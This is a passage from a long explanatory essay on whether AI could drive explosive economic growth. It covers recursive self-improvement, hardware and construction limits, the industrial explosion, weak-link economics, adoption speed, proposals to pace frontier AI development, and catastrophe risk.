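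These statements may be compatible. AI could save a lot of time on code, training data and debugging while the whole process, from an idea to a finished model, speeds up only a little. Google could also release models more often without improving them any faster over a year. The situation may also have changed between October and November, but six weeks is too short to establish a trend. The safety report deserves more weight on the overall speed of research because its purpose was to assess that speed, while Brin and Kavukcuoglu were talking about a product their company was selling.

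None of these companies has published the data needed to answer this question. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company that doubled its research speed once would get a lasting benefit, but its progress would keep accelerating only if each new model sped up research again by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

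### What a famous proof can tell us about growth

AI can already help to produce major new ideas, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks.

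Mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than 160 years, so the result is evidence that AI can do more than repeat or rearrange what people already know. It also suggests that AI is useful for more than routine research, although a person guided the approach in this case.

But we can't tell from a single proof, however important, whether m is larger than b. For growth to accelerate, discoveries have to speed up later discoveries. An algorithm that halves the cost of running AI does this directly. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no comparable effect on the supply of researchers, or on the cost of food, housing or electricity.

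Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof without a laboratory, factory or patients, so an AI system can try a huge number of approaches and quickly learn which ones work. Testing a new drug or a new kind of power station takes much longer, and more computing power helps with only part of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise output across the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near future. This would mainly affect work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. AI could then solve famous problems and improve its own algorithms at an increasing rate while gross world product kept growing at close to 3% a year.

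The gap might not last. A narrow system working to improve its benchmark scores could discover a way for AI to learn new jobs from a few examples and keep learning as it works. AI could then learn messy, practical work that is hard to check, and faster progress in algorithms could start to affect the rest of the economy.

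## How quickly could AI and its hardware reproduce?

A company can copy an AI program in moments, but the chips it runs on come from factories that take years to build. The growth equations in earlier sections ignore such delays. Ord includes them by describing self-improvement as a series of separate cycles, and he calls the length of one cycle the generation time. The human generation time is about 28 years.

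### When could growth reach infinity?

In Solomonoff's example from the first section, AI researchers repeatedly double their own speed, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Suppose instead that every round of improvement takes a full year, however fast the researchers think, because new chips take that long to make. To compensate, suppose also that each round increases their speed by the square of its current value, which is the r = 2 rule applied in yearly steps.

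| Turns completed | Years passed, shrinking turns | Speed | Years passed, one-year turns | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 16 | 4 | 1,806 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 32 | 5 | 3.3 million |
| Infinitely many | 4 | infinite | never | – |

With one-year turns, speed grows by 100% in the first year, 200% in the second and 600% in the third. Growth keeps accelerating, but speed stays finite because only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. If the same rule applied continuously, with no delay, speed would become infinite after one year.

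Ord proves more generally that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an unlimited one. Suppose the first generation takes a year. If each generation is 10% shorter than the last, all of them together take ten years, and speed becomes infinite by then even if each generation adds only one unit. If the generations instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total has no limit, so speed stays finite at every date, however large the gain per generation.

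A short doubling time is not evidence that the loop itself has become faster. In the fifth year of the one-year example, speed doubles almost eleven times, or about once every 34 days, although each turn of the loop still takes a year.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because AI research running ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

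### A faster steady rate, then a plateau

Ord suggests a path he finds quite plausible. In it, people at first do all the research and AI improves at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time stops falling, growth settles at a new, much faster steady rate. Eventually AI's capability approaches some limit and plateaus.

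For example, suppose each turn improves AI by 50%. If a turn takes a year, AI improves by 50% a year. If turns shorten to a month and no further, AI improves about 130-fold a year, and the growth rate stops rising. Growth accelerates only while turns are getting shorter, but anyone measuring it during that period could easily mistake this for the start of an endless acceleration.

The steady phase depends on every turn producing the same percentage gain. If diminishing returns to research reduce the gains, growth will slow sooner. If the gains keep getting larger, as in the one-year example above, growth will keep accelerating even after the generation time stops falling.

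### From seconds to decades

| Part of the loop | Typical time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a trained AI | moments | |
| Redesigning the software around a model | seconds | an agent rewriting its own instructions |
| Training a new model | months | |
| Building a data centre | four months at the very fastest | xAI's first Memphis site took 122 days |
| Building a factory that could make robots | six months to two years | Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days |
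| Building a chip factory | a few years | TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years |
| Building a nuclear power plant | up to a decade or more | Vogtle 3 in Georgia took about ten years |
| Replacing today's chip-printing technology | decades | |

The fastest loops can't improve AI much on their own. An AI agent might rewrite its own instructions every few seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A better model takes months to train, and beyond some point it also needs more or better chips.

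Hardware also takes longer to spread. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to produce millions of perfect humanoid robots. Existing factories could shorten that time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the factories now making 90 million cars a year could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots. The robots would still need chips, which car factories don't make.

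A slow step doesn't have to hold up everything else, because builders can start a thousand power plants at once while the old ones keep running. The growth rate of a machine economy therefore depends on both construction delays and how long its equipment takes to produce an equal amount of new equipment.

### Could a machine economy double in months?

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks a fully automated economy could double in well under a year. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he estimates how quickly each main part of such an economy would pay for itself:

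- An AI chip costs about $30,000 and performs roughly as many calculations as a human brain. If it did work worth $100 an hour, it would earn its price in 300 hours.
- An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000. With good enough software, it could replace several factory workers and pay for itself in less than a year.
- In the sunniest places, the most energy-efficient solar panels generate the energy used to make them in about eight months. Shulman expects better technology to cut this to about one month.

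He also uses living things to show that fast reproduction is physically possible. Some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours, and fruit flies, which have brains and bodies, can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks.

The estimate for chips is the least convincing. It assumes that AI's work keeps its present price, but Shulman expects the price of skilled work to collapse as AI workers multiply, so each new chip would take longer to pay for itself. He also acknowledges that faster expansion would make chips more expensive. The chipmaker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and equipment worth about $100 billion. It normally spreads the cost of that equipment over many years, but to double its capacity within a year it would have to pay for a second set almost at once.

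Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objects that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, so a whole industrial economy might take years to reproduce. Shulman replies that large animals are slow partly because food is scarce. With unlimited feed, farm chickens outgrow wild adults in six weeks. Copying a trained AI also avoids the years that people spend learning. This is a fairly good answer to the biological comparison, but it doesn't show how fast people or robots could build a chip factory.

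Hanson makes a similar estimate in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He argues that factories can usually double physical capital within weeks or months, so an economy with machine workers might double every month or so. But a factory that quickly produces goods worth as much as itself relies on mines, power stations and suppliers that may take much longer to do the same.

### Counting the whole supply chain

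Forethought starts from the fact that American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as the buildings and machines they use. At that rate, manufacturing could reproduce itself in about two years. Running factories day and night and having AI manage them better might reduce this to one year. A separate calculation starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. This estimate rises to roughly a year when it includes the cost of quickly building new factories.

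Forethought expects AI to bring a one-time gain first by directing human workers, perhaps raising physical output tenfold. After that, robots would get cheaper as factories gained experience, and the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Forethought calls the research note behind these estimates rough and has limited confidence in it.

If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, for example, and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Like Solomonoff's series, this one has a finite total, six years. But a minimum generation time would cut the series short. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and Forethought uses them as a cautious guide to how fast complex machines might eventually reproduce. In this example, robots would reach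 roughly that speed after five and a quarter years, when there would be 512 times as many as at the start, and their growth rate would then stop rising.

The most detailed estimate comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Steelmaking needs ore and electricity, machine-making needs steel, and building a steelworks needs machines. From these links and the equipment each industry uses, he calculates the fastest rate at which all of them could expand together. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds one obstacle at a time:

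| What the calculation includes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, with factories running day and night | 134% | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 120% | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 101% | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 80% | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 38% | 26 months |

Binder assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers, so growth in his model settles at a steady rate. The model therefore estimates a one-time rise in the growth rate. Even the growth rate in the last row is above the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but he measures physical output, not gross world product (GWP), which could grow more slowly if machine-made goods became very cheap.

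Construction delays matter less than one might expect. If new buildings took an average of two years to become useful, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 11 months to 17.

The economy also couldn't reach this speed immediately, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that if half of output went into investment and new equipment took six months to become useful, energy production would take about 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Its growth would accelerate from about 17% a year during the first doubling to 35% during the second, even with no improvement in technology.

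Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen. This is fair if his model leaves out nothing important, but the industry categories could hide a shortage of one crucial part. In an online discussion, Binder, posting as djbinder, said he was sceptical that chips would be the bottleneck because they make up a small share of the equipment required, but he admitted that he hadn't investigated in detail.

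### What slows construction now?

Growth in AI hardware already faces delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins finished chips together and connects them to other parts. These findings come from the International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, as reported by Asianet Newsable in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centre capacity than the local grids can now support.

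Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 in 2030. That is growth of about 16% a year, or a doubling in just under five years, which is much faster than the world economy grows but far slower than the rates in Binder's table.

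These shortages limit how fast hardware can expand but not how much could eventually exist. Their effect depends on whether suppliers can grow too. If the world could make only a fixed number of electrical transformers each year, the power supply would grow by a fixed amount each year and its percentage growth would fall. If transformer production doubled every two years, the power supply could grow exponentially. A machine economy would have to expand every part of its supply chain, including the suppliers that now have long waiting lists.

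### How much room is there?

Minerals would slow growth less than energy would. Binder estimates that after several doublings of the economy, mining a tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc might take two to three times as much equipment. Mining is such a small part of the economy that higher costs for all metals together would reduce the growth rate by only about two percentage points. Oil is a bigger problem, since making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power would take about a year and a half to double, compared with 11 months for one using fossil fuels at today's costs.

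Energy also limits how large the economy can become. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The table shows how long growth could continue under several energy limits if energy use rose in proportion to output.

| Source of energy | Multiple of today's use | Time to reach it at 3% growth | Time to reach it if energy use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's solar panels on 5% of the world's land | 14 | 89 years | 4 years |
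| Nuclear power, with as much warming as a doubling of carbon dioxide | 100 | 156 years | 7 years |
| 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 500 | 210 years | 9 years |
| Sunlight in the rest of the solar system | about a trillion | 935 years | 40 years |

The second row comes from waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. If nuclear plants supplied a hundred times today's energy use, they would add about 4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly as much as doubling carbon dioxide would trap. Solar power adds less heat because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the Earth anyway.

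The third row is based on Shulman's lower figure for the share of sunlight that people might capture. Land could run short before they captured that much, because even panels twice as efficient as today's would have to cover an area nearly as large as all the world's land. Shulman suggests floating some of the panels on the oceans, but accepts that a rich society might prefer to leave the oceans alone and move energy-intensive computing into space.

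The essay *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) criticises forecasts of explosive growth for assuming that knowledge can grow without limit, even though producing it takes resources. Even with such limits, an economy could grow explosively for ten years and then stop at a few hundred times its present size. More efficient technology would let output grow more than energy use.

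Expansion beyond the solar system wouldn't keep growth rates high either. Ord notes that even ships travelling near the speed of light could only reach a volume of space that grows with the cube of time. After 100 years, that volume would be growing by 3% a year, and after 1,000 years by 0.3%.

AI itself may reach a ceiling much earlier. Silicon chips and neural networks might stop improving long before they approached the limits of physics, or AI might lack the data to learn certain skills. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also warns that progress could slow well before reaching those limits.

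### Making the loop wait

Governments or companies could also deliberately lengthen the generation time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

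A compulsory wait in each turn of the loop would prevent infinite growth, since no turn could be shorter than the wait. It would slow a fast loop much more than a slow one. Adding 60 days would make a ten-month turn 20% longer and a ten-day turn seven times as long.

The growth that remained could still be extremely fast. If Solomonoff's researchers had to wait 60 days after each doubling, their speed would eventually grow about 68-fold a year. A 90-day wait would give 17-fold growth, and a 14-day wait about 70 million-fold. These figures assume that speed doubles every turn forever, which no real system could do, but they show that growth depends as much on the gain per turn as on the wait.

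Companies could also keep working while they waited. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. The exact delays depend on the forecasting model, but this explanation seems sound.

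Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. The AI Futures Project's Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the proposal is a step in the right direction but that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He expects this to require an international agreement because the United States isn't that far ahead of China. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

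The proposed wait applies to AI research, so it wouldn't directly slow the construction of robots or power plants. Shulman would accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month, to give people time to deal with new dangers. With monthly doubling, he says, as much could change in a single term of office as in the whole Industrial Revolution. But he doubts that one country's rules could slow growth for long, because investors would move to places that allowed it. Binder agrees, and thinks some country would always give in to the temptation to grow faster.

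They may underestimate how much a country would need from abroad to get started. In the interview, Wiblin notes that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. A small state could offer land and friendly laws, but until it had its own chip industry, the governments that control exports of those machines could still slow it down.

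## Could the work that stays with people hold growth down?

Chipmakers depend on a single Dutch company because nobody else makes machines that can do the same job. An economy full of AI workers might depend on people in a similar way. If AI did 95% of all tasks almost for free, but only people could do the rest, total output would depend mostly on how fast people did the remaining 5%.

A weak link is a task that is hard to replace and slow to improve, so it limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. Kremer built an economic model around this idea in 1993, the same year as his paper on population. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that he named it the O-ring model after the rubber seals that turned brittle in cold weather and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode.

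### Why a task that becomes free stops mattering

The size of the problem depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily people use more of one task when it gets cheaper relative to another. Tasks are poor substitutes if the elasticity is below 1. For example, suppose half of all spending goes on computing and half on nursing, and the elasticity is 0.5. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper relative to nursing, people use only ten times as much of it for each hour of nursing, so computing's share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. Another 100-fold fall in its relative price reduces that share to 1%.

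A task contributes to growth in proportion to its share of spending. At the start, making computing 10% more productive raises total output by about 5%, but by the end only by 0.1%. Growth in the whole economy slows towards the rate at which nursing becomes more productive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in 2019 that it could prevent explosive growth even if AI automated nearly everything.

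Computers seem to fit this pattern. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026).

They also give a formula for an extreme case, in which the supply of some tasks becomes unlimited and nothing else changes. If those tasks had a share s of total income, and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by:

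(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones uses a simple version in his talks, saying that unlimited software would make the United States only 2% richer because software is 2% of the economy. This assumes an elasticity of 0.5, which makes the exponent 1, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Under the same assumption, an unlimited supply of tasks with a 50% share would double output. The table shows the multiplier under other assumptions.

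| Share of income going to the tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 33% (all work done at a computer) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 108 |

For software, the elasticity hardly matters. For near-complete automation, it makes the difference between an economy that doubles and one that grows a hundredfold.

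Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks in the March 2026 version of their paper. They reason that tasks must be harder to substitute for each other than capital and labour are, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. One review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, though newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that other models of AI and growth use 0.5 to 0.67 for tasks. Jones, however, seems to have moved to a lower value. Conversable Economist reports that the published version of his essay gives a gain of only 19% for inputs with a 50% share, which fits an elasticity of 0.2.

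The formula also leaves out the fact that people whose work AI takes over can do other work. Suppose AI replaces half of all labour, which is about a third of the economy, and the elasticity is 0.3. Output rises by 19% if the displaced workers do nothing, and by about 48% if they all move to the remaining human tasks and do them equally well. Not every accountant can become a good electrician, so the true gain would probably be in between.

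### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti studied how much automation had contributed to American growth since 1950. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine once it is cheaper. The switch itself adds nothing to growth, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves much faster than a person would.

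They needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No such statistics exist, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. That means machines took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the number left would halve in about 40 years.

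They then looked at total factor productivity, the part of output that an increase in workers and machines can't explain. It grew by 1.2% a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, and people seem to have hardly improved. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvements would have made little difference.

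Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results also depend on the elasticity. At 0.5, the lost growth is 134% of the total, which means that productivity would have fallen after 1950. The general finding that growth required machines to keep taking on new tasks is more believable than the figure of 87%.

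### Simulations of the next century

Jones and Tonetti simulate future economic growth. In their model, new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for research, which produces more ideas. They run the model once with machines improving at the pace of American business in general, and once with all machines improving as fast as the computer industry's.

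They also try three assumptions about where automation ends. The figures in the first two rows of the table are newer ones that Jones presented in May 2026, and the rest come from the March paper. All the growth rates are for income per person.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Growth later | about 3% by the end of the century | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |
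| If machines eventually do every task | explodes after 2100 | infinite income before 2060 |
| If the human share shrinks towards zero but never gets there | rises very slowly towards 19% | infinite income before 2060 |
| If people always keep 3% of tasks | eventually falls to 0.5% | eventually falls to 0.5% |

The computer-industry simulation starts with growth at more than twice the actual US rate, so the economy is not on that path yet. Jones and Tonetti treat the two columns as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

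In the left-hand column, the three endings look the same for the next 75 years, so people living during that time could not tell from growth statistics whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or stagnation.

The figure of 19% is also very fragile. It comes from this formula:

long-run growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

Φ measures the strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and output, and n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 and assume that population grows by 1% a year forever. Growth would settle at 9% if Φ were 0.90 and at 32% if it were 0.97, but would never settle if Φ were 1 or above. The United Nations expects world population to stop growing this century, and with n at zero the formula gives no long-run growth unless Φ reaches 1. The slow start in this simulation therefore seems much more reliable than any of its long-run outcomes.

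### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make a narrower argument, about the next 10 to 15 years only. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, and that a textbook growth model with a few changes can turn this into explosive growth. But they think growth above 10% would need all of the following to hold:

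1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to messy jobs, personal relationships or scarce physical goods.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

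They suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. Over 15 years, people would become twice as rich with growth of only 4.7% a year, and ten times as rich with 16.6%. This is a good check on casual forecasts, but a tenfold rise isn't impossible just because it sounds enormous.

The five conditions are probably not all necessary. Binder's calculation in the last section gave 38% annual growth in physical output with no new technology beyond the robots and AI that replace workers, so a fully automated economy could grow very fast without the fifth condition. But robots that capable will probably exist within 15 years only if AI speeds up the research needed to build them. The conditions also tend to hold or fail together. For example, rapid progress in research would help AI to spread. Multiplying five separate probabilities would therefore make double-digit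 growth look less likely than it is.

### What if people prefer people?

People might keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Many customers would pay for a human teacher, priest or musician even if a machine did the work just as well. These services can't expand much, because there are only so many people to provide them.

Their effect on growth again depends on substitution, this time between the goods and services people buy. Suppose half of spending goes on machine-made goods, whose supply grows by 30% a year, and half on human services, whose supply never grows. Total output grows by about 15% a year at first. The table shows the results after ten years, when there are nearly 14 times as many machine-made goods.

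| Elasticity between machine-made goods and human services | Share of spending on machine-made goods | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 79% | 24% |

Growth nearly stops if people treat human services as something no quantity of goods can replace, but human services hardly slow it if people are happy to have a bigger house and see less live music. Nobody knows what people would choose in an economy with 14 times as many goods, because no society has had to make that choice within a decade.

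Work can also stay with people without being a weak link. Professional football may always need human players, but steel production doesn't depend on football. Such work slows the growth of machines and factories only if they need it, but it can still reduce the growth of GWP, which counts football tickets as well as steel. An economy could therefore build many robots and power stations while its official growth rate stayed modest.

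People could also respond to higher productivity by working less. If productivity rose by 30% and everyone cut their hours by 23%, people would be better off but output wouldn't rise. This could easily happen while people still do essential work. It would matter much less once machines did that work, because output would depend less on how many hours people worked.

The third condition raises an older worry, for which Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford. Ford argues that workers are also the customers for mass-produced goods, so an economy that automates most jobs must eventually decline. He is partly right, since people without wages would buy less. But somebody receives the income from everything an economy sells. If it goes to the owners of machines, they can spend it or build more machines. If they did neither, a slump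 would follow, but governments could prevent it by taxing some of the income and giving it to people who would spend it. Ford's argument is therefore better as a warning about a badly managed transition than as evidence of a permanent limit on growth.

### Adoption, rules and raw materials

New technology has usually taken decades to change the economy. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Electric lighting and home computers each took about 30 years to reach half of American households. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electric factory a "long-delayed and far from automatic business".

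There are more recent examples. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one part of the job, and when AI does that part, the rest of a radiologist's work can become more valuable.

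Slow adoption spreads a gain over more years. If AI did all the work people now do at computers, and output rose by the 48% calculated earlier, the gain would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth if adoption took ten years, but only 1.3 points if it took thirty.

Firms may adopt AI faster than they adopted electric motors. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit of the motors, whereas an AI worker that can read emails, join calls and use ordinary software would fit into an existing office. Moll and Imas reject a similar comparison, between AI and a million new workers arriving in the economy. They have a point while AI can do only some of a worker's tasks, because firms must then reorganise the work around it. The comparison becomes more accurate as AI can do more of the job.

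Regulation can restore weak links that technology has removed. If the law requires a doctor to approve every prescription, the number of doctors limits the number of prescriptions, however good the AI is. Conversable Economist lists slow organisational and political change among the likely bottlenecks, and either could easily outlast the technical ones.

However, the rules would have to apply almost everywhere to hold down world growth for long. Suppose countries with 5% of the world economy allowed full automation and grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%. The fast-growing countries would make up half of the world economy after about 13 years. This assumes they could keep buying chips, machinery and raw materials from everyone else, but other governments might prevent that, as the last section explained.

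Land and minerals are potential weak links that automation can't remove. The earlier calculation of growth with copied workers fixed their share of production at about 5%. If other inputs are poor substitutes for them, the last row of the first table applies instead. With everything else unlimited, output could rise at most 20-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and less than fourfold at 0.3. Better technology could raise these limits by getting more from each hectare or tonne, as it often has before.

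### A delay or a permanent limit?

Several critics accept Jones and Tonetti's point about weak links but think they are wrong about how long the links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that once human labour is no longer the weak link, the elasticity stops mattering and growth depends almost entirely on the pace of automation. He expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. After that, he thinks energy will limit growth more than people will.

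His point about the model is correct. In the simulations, growth explodes if machines take over the last human tasks, whatever the elasticity was before then. His date is much less certain, because it depends on AI's rapid progress on software and other computer-based tasks carrying over to physical ones. Wiring an old house, for example, involves cramped spaces, unexpected faults and a risk of fire, and a robot can't practise it millions of times an hour.

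Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks at once, but in reality inventors have most to gain from working on the worst bottlenecks. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else, and it has no digital workers that firms could multiply through investment. Jones and Tonetti also based their estimates on data that end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much of this work.

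The missing digital workers seem the most serious of these omissions, because the slow growth of human labour limits growth in the model. The point about bottlenecks is weaker, because inventors had the same incentive throughout the 20th century and the historical rate of automation already includes their efforts. General-purpose AI could bring a new ability to act on that incentive if it can learn almost any task. Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest changes than to build a better model.

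In the *Data-Driven Automation* model, the economy also becomes fully automated in the long run, even if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. The weak links that result determine how growth behaves on the way to full automation.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Jones, Bayesian Investor and Coey could all agree that growth would explode if machines did everything, and still disagree by decades about when machines will do so. Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100. None of them argues that growth will stay at 2% forever, although Jones takes seriously the possibility that AI will only keep growth from slowing, as electricity and computers may have done.

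If some essential task will always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at that task. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. We can't tell from how fast AI is improving whether there will always be such a task, because the last few tasks left to people may be unlike the others. A permanent preference for services provided by people could similarly limit GWP growth, and so could a shortage of natural resources that no technology can overcome.

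Output could still grow very large before reaching a permanent limit. If people always kept tasks with a 5% share, and the elasticity were 0.5, output could grow 20-fold before levelling off. Spread over 20 years, that is 16% a year. At an elasticity of 0.61, the gain would be 108-fold, or 26% a year over the same period. At 0.3, annual growth would be less than 7%. Depending on the elasticity, a small human share could allow a temporary surge that feels much like an explosion to the people living through it, or keep annual growth in single digits throughout.

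### A catastrophe could end growth first

Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. Jones argues that a large increase in output requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain, whereas breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. Someone could use an AI that was superb at software engineering but mediocre at everything else to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Growth might then stop while it was still close to 2%, long before the acceleration described in the economic models.

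The harm to long-run growth would depend on whether the economy could recover. An economy that lost half its output would need 23 years to regain it if it then grew by 3% a year, and less than three years if it grew by 30%. Human extinction would permanently end growth in anything people could enjoy.

Jones (2025) calculates what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for growth of 10% a year. If each doubling of income is equally valuable to them, they should accept a risk of as much as 33%. If each doubling is worth less than the last, which Jones finds more plausible, they should accept 2% or less. But AI might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halved death rates, people in the second case would accept a risk of about 25%, because they care about their total chance of dying, not the cause. The calculation includes only people alive now. Giving weight to future generations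 would make extinction much worse.

Jones's calculations also support spending far more on prevention. American policy often values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average annual output per head. He estimates that if the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the money reduces the risk.

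## Do growth figures and forecasts point to an acceleration?

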